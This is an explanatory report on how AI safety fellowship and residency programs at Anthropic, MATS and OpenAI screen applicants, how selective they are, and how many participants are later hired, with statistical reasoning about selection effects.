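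Anthropic has begun to relax the requirement that projects be empirical outside its safety program. In March 2026 it told safety applicants that they would work on "an empirical project" aligned with its priorities. For the economics and policy workstream that starts in January 2027, it asks only for a project aligned with its priorities, so a legal or historical argument could qualify. Anthropic still specifies empirical questions on the safety program's page for the same cohort.

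## How does Anthropic screen applicants?

Applicants go through several rounds of screening before hearing any mentor pitches. Anthropic sets the criteria, and Constellation runs the applications and interviews. Anthropic has published its criteria in some detail but describes the tests in a single sentence, so most of what outsiders know about the tests comes from people who took them.

### The published criteria

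The table compares the program's criteria at its launch in December 2024 with those of 2026. The 2026 column combines a March posting with the program page for the cohort that starts in January 2027.

| | December 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Strong skills, as one sign of a good fit | Fluency required |
| Speed | Coding speed, as evidence of research potential | Able to "implement ideas quickly" |
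| Degrees and awards | A top university program or competition awards, as evidence of technical excellence | No PhD needed |
| Research record | Previous research, as evidence of research potential | No published papers or machine learning experience needed |
| Field | Computer science, machine learning or similar | Also mathematics, physics and cybersecurity |
| Motivation | Excited about full-time empirical safety research | Excited to move into full-time empirical safety research |
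| Right to work | US or UK | US, UK or Canada |

Anthropic's Python requirement has become stricter. At launch, Anthropic listed strong Python skills among several signs that someone might be a good fit. By March 2026, its "Candidates must be" list had only two entries, fluent in Python and available full-time for four months. USC Viterbi, advertising the January 2027 round to its students, calls Python the main technical requirement.

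Anthropic now gives credentials less weight. It tells applicants that it cares "much more about your ability to execute on research than your credentials", and that past fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity as well as computer science. The change is smaller than it looks in the table, because Anthropic never required a doctorate or a paper, and at launch it already said it was just as interested in people who were new to the field. But it no longer suggests that a degree from a top program would help.

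Both lists favor people who can quickly turn an idea into a working experiment. Neither includes skill in constructing an argument or a proof. A theorist could meet every criterion if she codes well and wants to run experiments full-time.

### The tests

In March 2026, Anthropic listed an initial application with a reference check, then technical assessments and interviews, and finally a research discussion. It asked people to apply to either the safety or the security program, not both.

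Anonymous applicants have described these stages on websites about job interviews. The most detailed account in Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025) is from a London applicant who took an online coding test in September 2025, about a month after applying, and failed it. The invitation had explained what would come next for those who passed:

- a 55-minute live coding challenge that used only core Python
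- a 55-minute exercise in prompting and building software with language models
- a 15-minute research brainstorm with an Anthropic researcher

The online test lasted 90 minutes, according to another applicant. Someone who completed every round would therefore have spent 200 minutes on coding exercises and 15 minutes discussing research ideas. Time is only a rough guide to how much each part counted, and the selectors also considered the written application and references. But only people who did well enough on the online test reached the brainstorm.

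CodeSignal, a company that sells standardized coding tests, provides the online test, which has one programming problem with four levels of increasing difficulty. In January 2025 the task was to design a file system, which takes careful bookkeeping but little mathematics. The invitation sent to an applicant who took that test said that only completion, correctness and speed mattered, and that the code didn't have to be tidy. An applicant from November 2025 reported that each level stayed locked until the code passed every check on the previous one. Glassdoor's *Summer Fellowship Interview* (2026), by someone who took a test in December 2025, also describes four progressively harder levels.

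Applicants may not use AI on these tests. Exponent's *AI Safety Fellow Interview Experience* describes a final round in which the candidate had to complete two functions in a short Python program that processed a language model's output. Anthropic had explicitly forbidden help from a language model. The candidate found this odd because people would obviously use one on the job, and guessed that Anthropic wanted to see unaided thinking. The ban makes scores easier to compare, because otherwise they would depend partly on which AI model each applicant could afford. But it also means the test measures coding without AI, which fellows do less and less.

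The same candidate had a 15-minute brainstorm with a potential mentor, who asked how to align an AI model with its intended objectives and prevent harmful behavior. The mentor gave almost no feedback, and Anthropic had said beforehand that there was no right or wrong answer. This stage is probably the best opportunity for applicants whose strength is conceptual. But the candidate advised reading Anthropic's safety research beforehand and arriving with ideas, which is easiest for people who already share Anthropic's interests.

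The accounts disagree on some points. Glassdoor's *Fellowship Interview* (2026) mentions four or five interview rounds after the coding test and at least three recommendations. In March 2026, an applicant approached by a recruiter received the coding test only after passing a reference check, completed three of the four levels, and was turned down. Another applicant scored above the stated requirement but did not advance. The process may have changed between cohorts, or the applicants may have misremembered it. Every Glassdoor account is from someone who didn't get an offer, so successful fellows might describe the process differently.

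The tests also overlap with those of other programs. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes reusing a CodeSignal score from a recent application to Anthropic. In MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, 87 applicants had results from a take-home test that MATS apparently shared with the Anthropic program. Sharing tests saves applicants time, but a poor score can then hurt both applications.

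### How many people get in

Anthropic accepted 32 people into its second cohort from about 2,000 applicants, according to Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025). *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a May 2026 LessWrong guide, also lists 32 places and "2000+" applications, and puts the acceptance rate at 1.6% at most. Both sources may have taken their figures from what Anthropic told its new fellows, so the guide only weakly confirms the university's number. The program has grown a great deal since the second cohort, and Anthropic's program page doesn't give an acceptance rate for later ones.

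MATS has become much harder to get into. It accepted about a third of its applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure includes people who finished only the first stage of the application. Among those who finished every stage, the rate was about 7%. In an unsigned analysis of its application data, MATS (2026) reports about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 5.5%. Because the counting methods differ, it is hard to say whether MATS became any more selective between 2025 and 2026.

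MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose from 1,454 for summer 2025 to 2,210 for summer 2026. MATS kept its acceptance rate fairly steady only because it also offered more places.

On these figures, Anthropic's second cohort was about three times as selective as MATS. One likely reason is Anthropic's stipend, which is now also about three times as high. Another may be that applying to Anthropic takes less effort. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes spending 35 to 40 hours on an application for autumn 2026, including at least 20 on essays for nine groups of mentors. Anthropic matches fellows with mentors after admission, so its application probably takes less work, and more people with little chance of success may apply.

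The lack of formal requirements also means less when the acceptance rate is low. The guide estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the typical person admitted to a full-time paid safety fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference, or something equivalent. Anthropic will consider people without papers, but they compete with many who have them. The Virginia Tech student, Bilgehan Sel, was already researching how language models can make safe decisions. His adviser praised his ability to turn a complex theoretical idea "into a real, working system", which is close to Anthropic's criteria.

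### Who the work-authorization rule excludes

Fellows must have the right to work full-time in the US, the UK or Canada and must live in that country during the program. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. At launch, when the program covered only the US and UK, Anthropic said it might accept people based elsewhere case by case. The March 2026 posting doesn't include this exception.

The rule excludes most researchers who live outside these countries, however well they might do on the tests. A programmer in Lagos or Bangalore would have to get a work permit for a four-month placement without an employer to sponsor it, which is difficult. Most citizens of the European Union would have the same problem in London. Foreign students at American, British or Canadian universities are in a better position, since their visas often allow some full-time work.

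Anthropic doesn't explain the rule, but one reason may be that fellows aren't its employees and work visas are usually tied to an employer. Short research programs can avoid this problem. According to cleverhack, MATS will sponsor a J-1, a US visa for exchange visitors, for participants who need one. At launch, Anthropic argued that safe AI requires a diversity of perspectives, and the rule makes that diversity harder to achieve.

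The work authorization requirement also affects the acceptance rate. Virginia Tech describes the 2,000 applicants as global, so some may not have been eligible. If a quarter had no right to work in a permitted country, the rate among the rest would have been about 2.1%.

### How a skill test changes the mix of people

A coding test can greatly reduce the share of theorists in a fellowship even if nobody designed it to exclude them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply to a fellowship that relies on coding tests, and 300 of them lean toward theory. If the fellowship admits 2% of the theorists and 6% of the other 700, it takes 6 theorists and 42 others. Theorists would then be 30% of the applicants but only 12.5% of those admitted.

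In general, if a fraction s of the applicants are theorists and they pass at rate p, while everyone else passes at rate q, the theorists' share of those admitted is

sp / (sp + (1 − s)q).

For a given pool of applicants, this share depends only on the ratio of p to q. A fellowship that admitted 0.2% of theorists and 0.6% of other applicants would also end up with 12.5% theorists.

In practice, a stricter test tends to make the ratio worse. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and theorists score half a standard deviation lower on average. If half of the other applicants pass, about 31% of theorists do, and they make up 21% of those admitted. If the pass mark rises until only 6% of the others pass, just 2% of theorists do, and their share of those admitted falls to the 12.5% in the example. A program that accepts one applicant in sixty can therefore turn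 a moderate difference in average scores into a large difference in who gets in.

A fellowship can have the same effect by the way it weights its criteria. To rank applicants for experimental projects in summer 2026, MATS used the formula

score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S,

where R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills such as communication. Mathematics made up a fifth of T, and therefore 7% of the whole score, while the two kinds of engineering made up 28%. MATS also multiplied R by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was far from the mentors' work. A mathematician with an R of 90 from a distant field would get 54, less than a machine learning researcher with an R of 60. These weights are reasonable for choosing people to run experiments, and MATS had a separate track for theory. Anthropic hasn't published any weights and has no theory track in its safety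 program.

The example assumes that theorists code less well under time pressure, which may be wrong, since many mathematicians and physicists program every day. However, the guide on LessWrong describes two common types of fellow: scientists from other fields with little coding experience, and engineers with little research experience. A coding test at the start is harder on the scientists. The London applicant who failed the September 2025 test had studied something other than computer science and found it challenging, but that is one person's experience. There may also be few theorists among Anthropic's applicants, because the posting asks for people who are excited about experiments.

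To find out whether theorists fail the coding test more often than equally experienced applicants who prefer experiments, Anthropic or Constellation would have to know applicants' coding experience, record their research interests before the test, and count how many in each group pass each stage. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* comes close, since it follows applicants through the process by research track. But applicants could choose several tracks, so a person who chose both theory and experiments counts in both.

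A second comparison would show whether the pass mark is in the right place. Researchers could compare what people who scored just above and just below it achieved over the next two years. If the groups did about equally well, the program could lower the mark without losing much. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an evaluation specialist who reviewed 17 programs, including Anthropic's, argues that studies of past participants would be cheap and wouldn't slow anything down. The specialist complains that the field spends heavily on such programs without knowing whether they work.

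### Are coding tests fairer than credentials?

With more than 60 applicants for each place, Anthropic can't interview everyone. Without a test, it would probably have to sort people by university, publications and references, which all depend partly on money, location and personal contacts. A 90-minute coding test costs little to take, and software checks whether the code works regardless of who wrote it, so a self-taught programmer can get the same score as a graduate of a famous university.

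MATS found that a recommendation from someone at an AI safety organization was more strongly associated with selection than any other type of reference. Such a recommendation may well be informative, but people who already work near the field can get one much more easily. Anthropic's coding test at least gives outsiders a way to prove themselves without knowing anyone.

The evidence on whether coding tests measure the right thing is less favorable. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared coding scores with admission decisions and mentors' later ratings in three successive cohorts. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% if scores were unrelated to admission. But among participants, the correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02,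 where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, so the scores barely predicted how well a fellow would do.

MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because mentors could rate only the people who got in, and the test may have kept out people who would have struggled with the work. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball players are best, although it matters a great deal for becoming one. The samples were also small, with 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort.

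In two of the three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for their knowledge of AI safety (correlations of −0.18 and −0.33), and in all three they got somewhat lower ratings for commitment to the mission. Mentors may have accepted weaker programmers mainly when those applicants knew a lot about safety, which would produce this pattern among fellows even if good programmers in general care just as much about safety. If so, a strict pass mark for coding would have turned away some of the applicants who understood the risks best.

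Publication record was the most consistent predictor of mentors' ratings. This complicates Anthropic's position that execution matters much more than credentials, since a paper is both a credential and evidence that someone can finish research. Selectors may have to choose between a measure that is more open to outsiders and one that predicts ratings somewhat better. They would learn little from either, because everything in the applications together accounted for only 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort.

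MATS has since tried a different approach. For autumn 2026, it gave applicants for experimental projects a coding test, which they took with an AI assistant, and a separate test of research judgment, in which they read about a fictional situation involving AI, proposed explanations and decided which follow-up investigations should come first. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is an account by an applicant with no machine learning experience on their résumé, who scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently one of the lower results. A group of mentors at OpenAI accepted them anyway. The applicant believes their essay, a detailed research proposal, was the main reason they got an interview.

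## How many fellows are hired afterwards?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic reported that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had gone on to work there full-time. This conversion rate covers only people who got into the program. Anthropic accepted about one applicant in sixty for its second cohort, so if 36% of that cohort had been hired, about one applicant in 175 would have gotten a job.

### Anthropic's figures

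Anthropic published its first results on December 11, 2025, according to *Anthropic AI Fellows Program*, Blockchain News' summary of the announcement. Anthropic has since revised the numbers, and each version covers a slightly different group.

| Published | Fellows covered | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First cohort | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% joined full-time |
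| March 2026 | Previous cohorts | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| Autumn 2026 | All fellows for papers, past cohorts for jobs | Over 65% published work | Over 35% joined full-time |

The December and March job figures look the same, but one counts offers and the other counts hires. A fellow who gets an offer but returns to a doctorate or joins another lab counts only as an offer. Someone who gets no offer at the end but is hired through an ordinary application six months later counts as a hire, and perhaps not as an offer. Both figures could be true of the same fellows if almost everyone who got an offer accepted it, or if Anthropic made offers to well over 40%. For example, if half the fellows got offers and 84% of those accepted, 42% would have joined.

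In June 2026, Rumage reported that 25% to 50% of past fellows had received an offer. The wide range may mean that the rate varied between cohorts.

Unlike the earlier offer figure, Anthropic's latest figure is also limited to fellows who joined "to work full-time on AI safety". If Anthropic applies those words strictly, a fellow who took a job on a team that makes models more capable doesn't count.

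### Why the later figures are lower

The fall in the conversion rate may just be chance. Anthropic planned the first cohort for 10 to 15 people. If it had 14 fellows and Anthropic hired six, the rate was 43%, and one fewer hire would have made it 36%. If every fellow had a 36% chance of a job, a cohort of 14 would produce six or more hires about 39% of the time.

The drop in publications is larger, most likely because recent fellows haven't finished writing. A survey that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025 shows how large this effect can be. Among the 106 former participants whose responses MATS analyzed by cohort, about 77% of the 73 from older cohorts had published something since the program, compared with only 36% of the 33 from the two newest. Nothing suggests that the newer participants were worse researchers. The combined figure is 64%, very close to Anthropic's figure for all its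 fellows.

The same arithmetic could explain Anthropic's whole decline. If 150 fellows finished some time ago and 80% of them have published, while 50 are recent and only 20% have, the overall rate is 65%. Anthropic could check this by reporting the rate only for fellows who finished at least six months earlier.

This explanation works less well for the hiring figure, because Anthropic counts only past cohorts. Some of those fellows may still be finishing a degree before they start work, but most have had a chance to receive an offer.

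The program's expansion beyond safety research probably came too late to explain the lower figures. The broader program first took applications in spring 2026, for cohorts starting in July or later. A four-month fellowship that began in July ended in November, but Anthropic published the lower figures while it was taking applications for an October 18 deadline. Few, if any, fellows in the new workstreams could have finished by then. Those fellows could lower the rate in 2027, especially if Anthropic keeps counting only jobs in safety.

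The effect of larger cohorts is harder to judge. The program has grown since its pilot, and a bigger cohort could include weaker candidates or produce more good ones than Anthropic has jobs for. But the number of applicants has probably grown too, and so has the company. To separate these effects, an outsider would need the size of each cohort and the number of people Anthropic hired from it.

Anthropic doesn't publish how many fellows have finished the program or how many it hired, so the total number of hires can only be estimated. If 150 fellows had finished by autumn 2026, at least 53 had joined the company, and if 180 had finished, at least 63 had. Anthropic also doesn't say which teams former fellows joined, how many turned down an offer, how many of those it hired are still there, or what happened to the people it rejected.

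Anthropic also says it has supported "many more" fellows to do safety work at other organizations. If that means more people than it hired itself, over 70% of past fellows are now in full-time safety jobs. But the phrase could equally mean a substantial additional number, and then the share might be 50%.

### A long work trial

From the start, Anthropic told applicants that doing well in the program could lead to a job. It did not guarantee offers, but noted in its launch announcement that "several Anthropic staff originally started out as collaborators outside of Anthropic". In the summer of 2025, it told applicants that such collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire".

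The program's structure at that time also resembled a trial. A job ad for its lead, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Fellows Program Lead, Alignment Science*, describes fellowships of about two months, with four more possible depending on progress and performance. Mentors therefore had to decide early whether a fellow should continue. Anthropic wanted a lead with experience in "recruiting, evaluating, and placing technical talent", which are a recruiter's skills as much as a research manager's.

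In the same ad, Anthropic wrote that the fellowship "and similar programs" had recently led to a majority of the Alignment Science team's papers and new hires. Only one cohort of fellows had started by then, so much of the credit probably belongs to the similar programs, such as MATS. The statement also describes the share of new hires who came from these programs, not the share of fellows who were hired. If six of a team's ten hires came from a cohort of 30 fellows, then fellows make up 60% of the hires, but only 20% of the fellows got jobs.

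A trial of several months is useful to an employer because applications predict performance poorly, as the mentors' ratings at MATS showed. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes fine-grained ranking within the top fifth of applicants as "largely guesswork", because so much depends on the project and the mentor. An Anthropic mentor who has met a fellow every week for four months has seen how that person chooses experiments and reacts when one fails, which is hard to see in a 15-minute research brainstorm.

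Fellows also learn about the employer, and someone new to AI safety can find out whether they like the work before leaving another career for good. The risk is greater for someone who has to quit a permanent job to take part, since most fellows don't go on to work at Anthropic and the stipend ends after four months unless Anthropic extends the fellowship.

On the spring 2026 terms, Anthropic spends about $125,000 on each fellow in stipend and research money. With 36% of fellows joining the company, that comes to about $350,000 per hire, not counting mentors' time. Anthropic also gets the research, including the work of fellows who go elsewhere.

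Anthropic has changed its selection criteria in a way that should raise the share of fellows it hires, whatever they learn during the program. At launch it asked for an interest in full-time safety research without naming an employer. By the summer of 2025 it also wanted people "interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", and it kept that wording in March 2026. Fellows who meet this criterion are more likely to accept an offer. Researchers who want to found an independent organization, or who object to working for a company that builds frontier models, fit the description less well.

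### Where individual fellows went

Alex Cloud, one of the few fellows whose path is easy to follow, went from fellow to employee and mentor in well under two years. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives his affiliation as the Anthropic Fellows Program. MATS now lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff in Alignment Science and as a MATS mentor in a group called Team Shard.

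Before the fellowship, Cloud had earned a doctorate in statistics from North Carolina State University and done applied research in reinforcement learning at Amazon and at Riot Games, a video game company. With that background he could probably have found a research job at an AI company without the fellowship, though perhaps not in alignment and perhaps not as soon.

Nina Panickssery took a similar route through a different program. She was a MATS participant in 2023, then joined Anthropic and has since mentored others, according to MATS. In December 2024, Anthropic named her as a potential mentor for its first fellows, a role that includes helping to choose projects, and it named her again in March 2026.

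None of the fellows behind Anthropic's best-known projects had appeared on its published mentor lists by March 2026. Those lists name only example mentors, and the first cohort had finished no more than a few months earlier, so it was early to expect many former fellows on them. Former fellows who become mentors will pitch their own projects, and their taste in research will partly reflect the projects they were given as fellows.

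These two careers may not be typical, because Anthropic doesn't publish a list of its fellows, and outsiders can most easily trace people who wrote a well-known paper or whose employer has a page about them. Someone who went back to a previous job after a failed project leaves almost no public record.

### What happened to MATS alumni

MATS has published more about its former participants than Anthropic has. In August 2026, MATS reported 631 alumni and said that 75% of those who had graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. MATS also reports that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. It still gave the 75% figure on its site in November.

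A year earlier, in 2025, MATS reported a slightly higher figure. It said that 80% of the people who had graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security, more than 200 of them at organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The later figure also includes everyone who graduated during 2025, and it is unclear whether older alumni left the field or newer ones found it harder to get in.

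The 75% from MATS counts anyone who works in the field, whether for Anthropic, another employer or a nonprofit they founded, while Anthropic's 35% covers only jobs at Anthropic. The closest equivalent for Anthropic's fellows would also include the "many more" who work on safety elsewhere, but Anthropic does not give that number.

The MATS percentages also depend on who counts as working on safety. In its 2024 analysis of alumni careers, MATS put three people in a separate category for work on AI capabilities. Two of them were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a new model, although one described the job as "alignment and pretraining".

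That analysis relied on replies from 72 alumni, 46% of those MATS asked. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment. People with good news are more likely to answer a survey like this. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were working on alignment, the share among everyone asked was 36%, and if all of them were, it was 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share is much less certain than the 78% figure suggests.

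The 2025 survey had the same weakness, and MATS warns that its results are biased toward engaged and successful alumni. Its employment figures are also inconsistent. The cohort breakdown puts between 83% and 100% of respondents at AI safety organizations, while the written summary gives a range starting at 50%. The publication figures don't have this problem, so they are more useful.

MATS also asked alumni what the program had done for them. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from a mentor. Skills were the most common answer, although the written summary gives more prominence to connections and credentials. Résumé, connections and references together were named more than twice as often as skills. These three benefits help the individual get a job, but they add less to the field if an equally good researcher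 without the connections misses out as a result.

### Would the fellows have been hired anyway?

A conversion rate doesn't measure how much the program contributed to a fellow's later career. Anthropic chooses its fellows from a very large pool, partly for qualities it wants in employees. Many probably arrive with a strong publication record and would have found research jobs without a fellowship.

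Anthropic reports the share of fellows it hires. The program's effect on their chances of being hired is the difference between that share and the share Anthropic would have hired if the program had never existed. Nobody can observe the second share, because those fellows did take part. If Anthropic hired 36% of fellows and would have hired 20% of them without the program, the program raised their chances by 16 percentage points. If it would have hired only 5%, the program raised their chances by 31 points.

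Rejected applicants seem to offer a solution, but a simple comparison with them would exaggerate the effect. If Anthropic later hires a share r of them, the gap between the two groups is

h − r = (h − c) + (c − r).

The last term is the advantage fellows had before they started. If r is 4% and c is 20%, the gap is 32 points, and half of it comes from selection.

Some of the applicants Anthropic rejects will also get into MATS or Astra, or return as Anthropic fellows a year later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 MATS applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. Comparing fellows with rejected applicants would therefore partly compare one program with another, and could make Anthropic's look less useful than it is.

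The program may still have a large effect. Anthropic designed it for talented people who didn't know how to move into safety research, and for them c may be close to zero. An ordinary hiring manager has little evidence for judging a physicist without a machine learning publication, and a four-month project provides some. Anthropic made a similar case when it announced its new residency, saying that the fellowship demonstrated how quickly new researchers can contribute to the field. The fellows' papers support that claim about speed, but they don't show whether the same people would have written papers elsewhere.

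The effect on an individual may also differ from the effect on the field. If Anthropic had a fixed number of safety jobs, a fellow who got one would take it from somebody else, and the field would gain only the difference in quality between the two. If Anthropic instead has more jobs than suitable candidates, each additional good researcher adds to the field without displacing anyone. The company argued at launch that the field needed a broader pool of researchers, which suggests the second situation, but it hasn't published how many safety positions go unfilled.

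A lottery among borderline applicants would give a much better estimate of the program's effect on careers. Anthropic could admit its clear first choices as usual, then draw lots for the remaining places among applicants it can't confidently rank. Those who got places and those who didn't would be similar on average, so a later difference in their careers would be due mostly to the program. MATS regards ranking among strong applicants as mostly guesswork, so drawing lots should barely lower the quality of the fellows chosen.

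One cohort probably wouldn't be enough. With 30 people admitted by lot and 30 turned down, a difference between 36% and 16% in later hiring would be less than twice its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. With 100 people in each group, it would be more than three times the standard error. At the program's present size, Anthropic could probably reach that number over a few cohorts, provided it kept in touch with the people it turned down.

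## How do the OpenAI and Google DeepMind programs select people and projects?

OpenAI has run research programs for outsiders since 2018. Its early programs trained newcomers in machine learning, while the current ones recruit researchers or pay for safety work. Google DeepMind mostly takes university students, whom its teams choose for particular projects. Neither company publishes how many people apply or what share it later hires, so outsiders must rely on job postings and what staff have told applicants.

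### From Scholars and Fellows to the Residency

In March 2018, OpenAI (2018) offered stipends to 6 to 10 people from underrepresented groups in science and engineering to study deep learning (the training of large neural networks) full-time for three months. Most of the Scholars worked remotely. They got $7,500 a month, $25,000 in cloud computing credits and at least an hour a week with a mentor. They wrote a weekly blog post and released the code of a project. Applicants had to know Python and some calculus and linear algebra, but they didn't need a degree. OpenAI hoped to hire some of the Scholars, but its stated aim was a more diverse field.

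One of OpenAI's selection criteria was "impact on you". It wanted to know why its help would let an applicant achieve something otherwise out of reach, which a conversion rate doesn't measure. Selecting this way means turning down some strong candidates because they would succeed anyway. A year later, the criteria listed in *OpenAI Scholars 2019* (Pilipiszyn, Schiavo and Brockman) no longer included "impact on you", and technical skills had moved from last on the list to first.

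OpenAI had a separate Fellows program for people who wanted to change careers. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) describes it as a six-month apprenticeship for people without a formal background in AI. Fellows spent two months working through a curriculum and writing a research proposal based on their own interests, then four months carrying it out with a mentor. The suggested topics were robotics, generative models and multi-agent reinforcement learning, and none was specific to safety. OpenAI gave priority to applicants who could join the company afterwards.

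OpenAI hired many of its first fellows. Hall (2018), in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018*, reported that all six members of the first class had finished and that "a number" were joining the staff. OpenAI hired all six members of the second class (OpenAI, 2019). If "a number" meant at least two, OpenAI hired eight or more of its first twelve fellows. Their research was in general machine learning. Yilun Du, for example, worked on energy-based models, which give realistic data a low score and unrealistic data a high one, and can generate an image by searching for one with a low score. OpenAI published his finding that these models produced better samples than other methods of the same general type.

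OpenAI merged the two programs into the Residency, whose first cohort started in April 2022. It replaced the curriculum with work on its teams' active projects and set up one track for software engineers and another for researchers from other sciences. OpenAI had hired more than 20 people full-time through the older programs in three years. These hires made up one in six members of its technical staff, which implies a technical staff of roughly 120.

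Jackie Hehir, the Residency's manager, said in an August 2024 information session that the Scholars program was for people pursuing doctorates or other higher degrees (OpenAI, 2025). In its 2018 call, however, OpenAI welcomed applicants of all experience levels and dismissed the need for a PhD as a myth. The program may have changed before the merger.

### Who gets into the Residency

The Residency has no formal education or work requirements. Applicants must be extremely good programmers, be comfortable with linear algebra, statistics, probability and calculus, and be able to carry out complex projects on their own. Academics must take leave from their posts to take part.

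Hehir said residents had to meet the same technical bar as permanent staff but went through different interviews. OpenAI's usual interviews would have favored people who already worked in machine learning, which would have defeated the purpose of the program, so OpenAI tested residents on the foundations instead. It has hired professional poker players, who weren't researchers but were very good at statistics.

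OpenAI seems to look for a different kind of person than it did in 2024, when Hehir wanted people with somewhat established research careers in fields such as applied mathematics, physics or chemistry. The posting for the 2026 round listed builders, hackers and early-stage founders first among suitable applicants, and also mentioned success in Olympiads and hackathons. Granted AI's copy of the program page refers to "a growing emphasis on early builders". One likely reason, which Hehir had already pointed out, is that undergraduates can now use powerful models and buy their own processors, so they can do impressive practical work before joining a research group.

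Selection starts with a résumé, and Hehir recommended that applicants link to their code or to a website showing their research. Applicants who advance have an introductory call, coding and mathematics interviews, and interviews about their motivation, in which OpenAI's mission tends to come up. They also talk to teams that might take them. OpenAI's *Interview guide* gives a similar order for its ordinary jobs, with a résumé review that usually takes a week. For the 2026 round, OpenAI planned several technical assessments over multiple weeks and expected to start interviewing as early as January.

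OpenAI doesn't tell applicants how they did on the tests. Hehir advised practicing on sites such as CodeSignal, which supplies Anthropic's coding test. Hart Andrin, a former resident who spoke at the same session, advised people new to AI to lean toward programming. He thought they needed some theory, but less than many online guides suggest. A mathematician who can't code well would therefore struggle to get into either company's program. But Hehir said some teams cared less about engineering and preferred someone with deep experience of exploratory research, such as a physicist who studies black holes.

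The Residency is more open than Anthropic's fellowship to people from abroad, because OpenAI sponsors visas and helps with relocation. Andrin, a Canadian, came to San Francisco this way. However, all residents have to work in San Francisco, while Anthropic's fellows can also work in Britain or Canada.

Hehir expected to hire a little over 30 residents in 2024 and said there were between 10 and 20 at any one time. These figures are consistent, since 30 people staying six months each would average 15 at a time. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of applicants, so outsiders can't calculate an acceptance rate.

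### Who chooses a resident's project

OpenAI places each resident on a team before the program begins. Hehir said she looked for teams whose work suited a candidate's skills and interests, but some teams had no time for a newcomer. Candidates have little basis for choosing a team themselves, because much of the research is confidential and OpenAI can share only some of it even under a nondisclosure agreement. Andrin said he couldn't have named a preferred team before he joined because he didn't know what any of them did.

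A resident starts with an introductory project and works closely with a mentor for the first 60 to 90 days. The resident then gets a larger project and presents the work halfway through the program and again at the end. Hehir says the team assigns this main project and that it is important to the company. According to Granted AI's copy of the program page, residents define and scope projects together with their mentors. Both descriptions could be accurate if the team sets the topic and the resident helps settle the details.

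The 2018 Fellows had more say over their projects than residents do, since they wrote their own proposals. In exchange, residents work on something a team needs, so the team has good reason to help them. Andrin said that colleagues on other teams had assumed he was a permanent employee. But a resident who wants to study a risk that no OpenAI team is working on has nowhere to do it.

### How many residents stay

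Fortune reported in July 2025 that nearly every resident who performed well received a full-time offer, and that every resident who got an offer had accepted it. The first claim covers only residents OpenAI judged to have performed well, so it doesn't show the overall offer rate. If 20 of 30 residents performed well and 19 of them got offers, the offer rate would be 95% among good performers but 63% overall. Hehir said only that the overall rate was very high. She didn't want it to reach 100%, since the program was meant to take some risks on people.

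OpenAI was more cautious in the 2026 posting, writing that "some" residents might be considered for jobs, depending on performance and business needs. The company may plan to hire a smaller share, or it may only want to avoid making a promise. It tells residents that they don't compete with one another for places.

OpenAI probably hires a larger share of its residents than Anthropic does of its fellows, though no figure is available for OpenAI. Anthropic has hired over 35% of its fellows. OpenAI asks applicants to be open to a full-time role and selects residents for teams that have room for them. Residents are already employees with a team and a salary, which was $210,000 a year in 2024 and is now about $220,000, so they can accept an offer without moving or changing employers. Hehir said that some former residents had become managers and that many were now mentoring new residents.

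### How much of the Residency is safety research?

OpenAI doesn't report how many residents work on safety. Residents can join any part of its research organization, and Hehir's examples were the teams behind ChatGPT's models, the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E. She said some candidates feel strongly about safety, which she considers when matching them. The 2026 posting uses the word "safety" only in its standard description of the company.

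The program page features four publications, according to Granted AI:

- *Solving math word problems* (October 2021)
- *A research agenda for assessing the economic impacts of code generation models* (March 2022)
- *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023)
- *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (May 2023)

Two of these papers were published before the Residency's first cohort started, so they presumably came from the Scholars and Fellows programs. The paper on neurons is interpretability research, which is part of AI safety.

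The paper on process supervision is harder to classify. Andrin used it as an example of a typical resident's project, though he hadn't worked on it. A language model writes out its solution to a math problem step by step, and the researchers train a second model to judge whether each step is correct. They generate many solutions to a new problem and keep the one the second model rates highest. One simple way to rate a solution is to multiply the probabilities that its steps are correct. A solution with ten steps at 95% each gets about 60%, and one with ten steps at 99% gets about 90%.

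The method makes a model better at mathematics, which is a gain in capabilities. It could also help people supervise a model by showing them where its reasoning went wrong, not just that its answer was wrong. Whether a resident on such a project counts as a safety researcher depends on which use one considers more important. The four publications that OpenAI chose for its own page are too few to estimate what share of the program's work is on safety, but they suggest that it is a minority. Some participants have gone on to work on safety, including Jonathan Ward, a former Scholar and Fellow who returned to OpenAI in 2022 as a researcher on its Alignment team.

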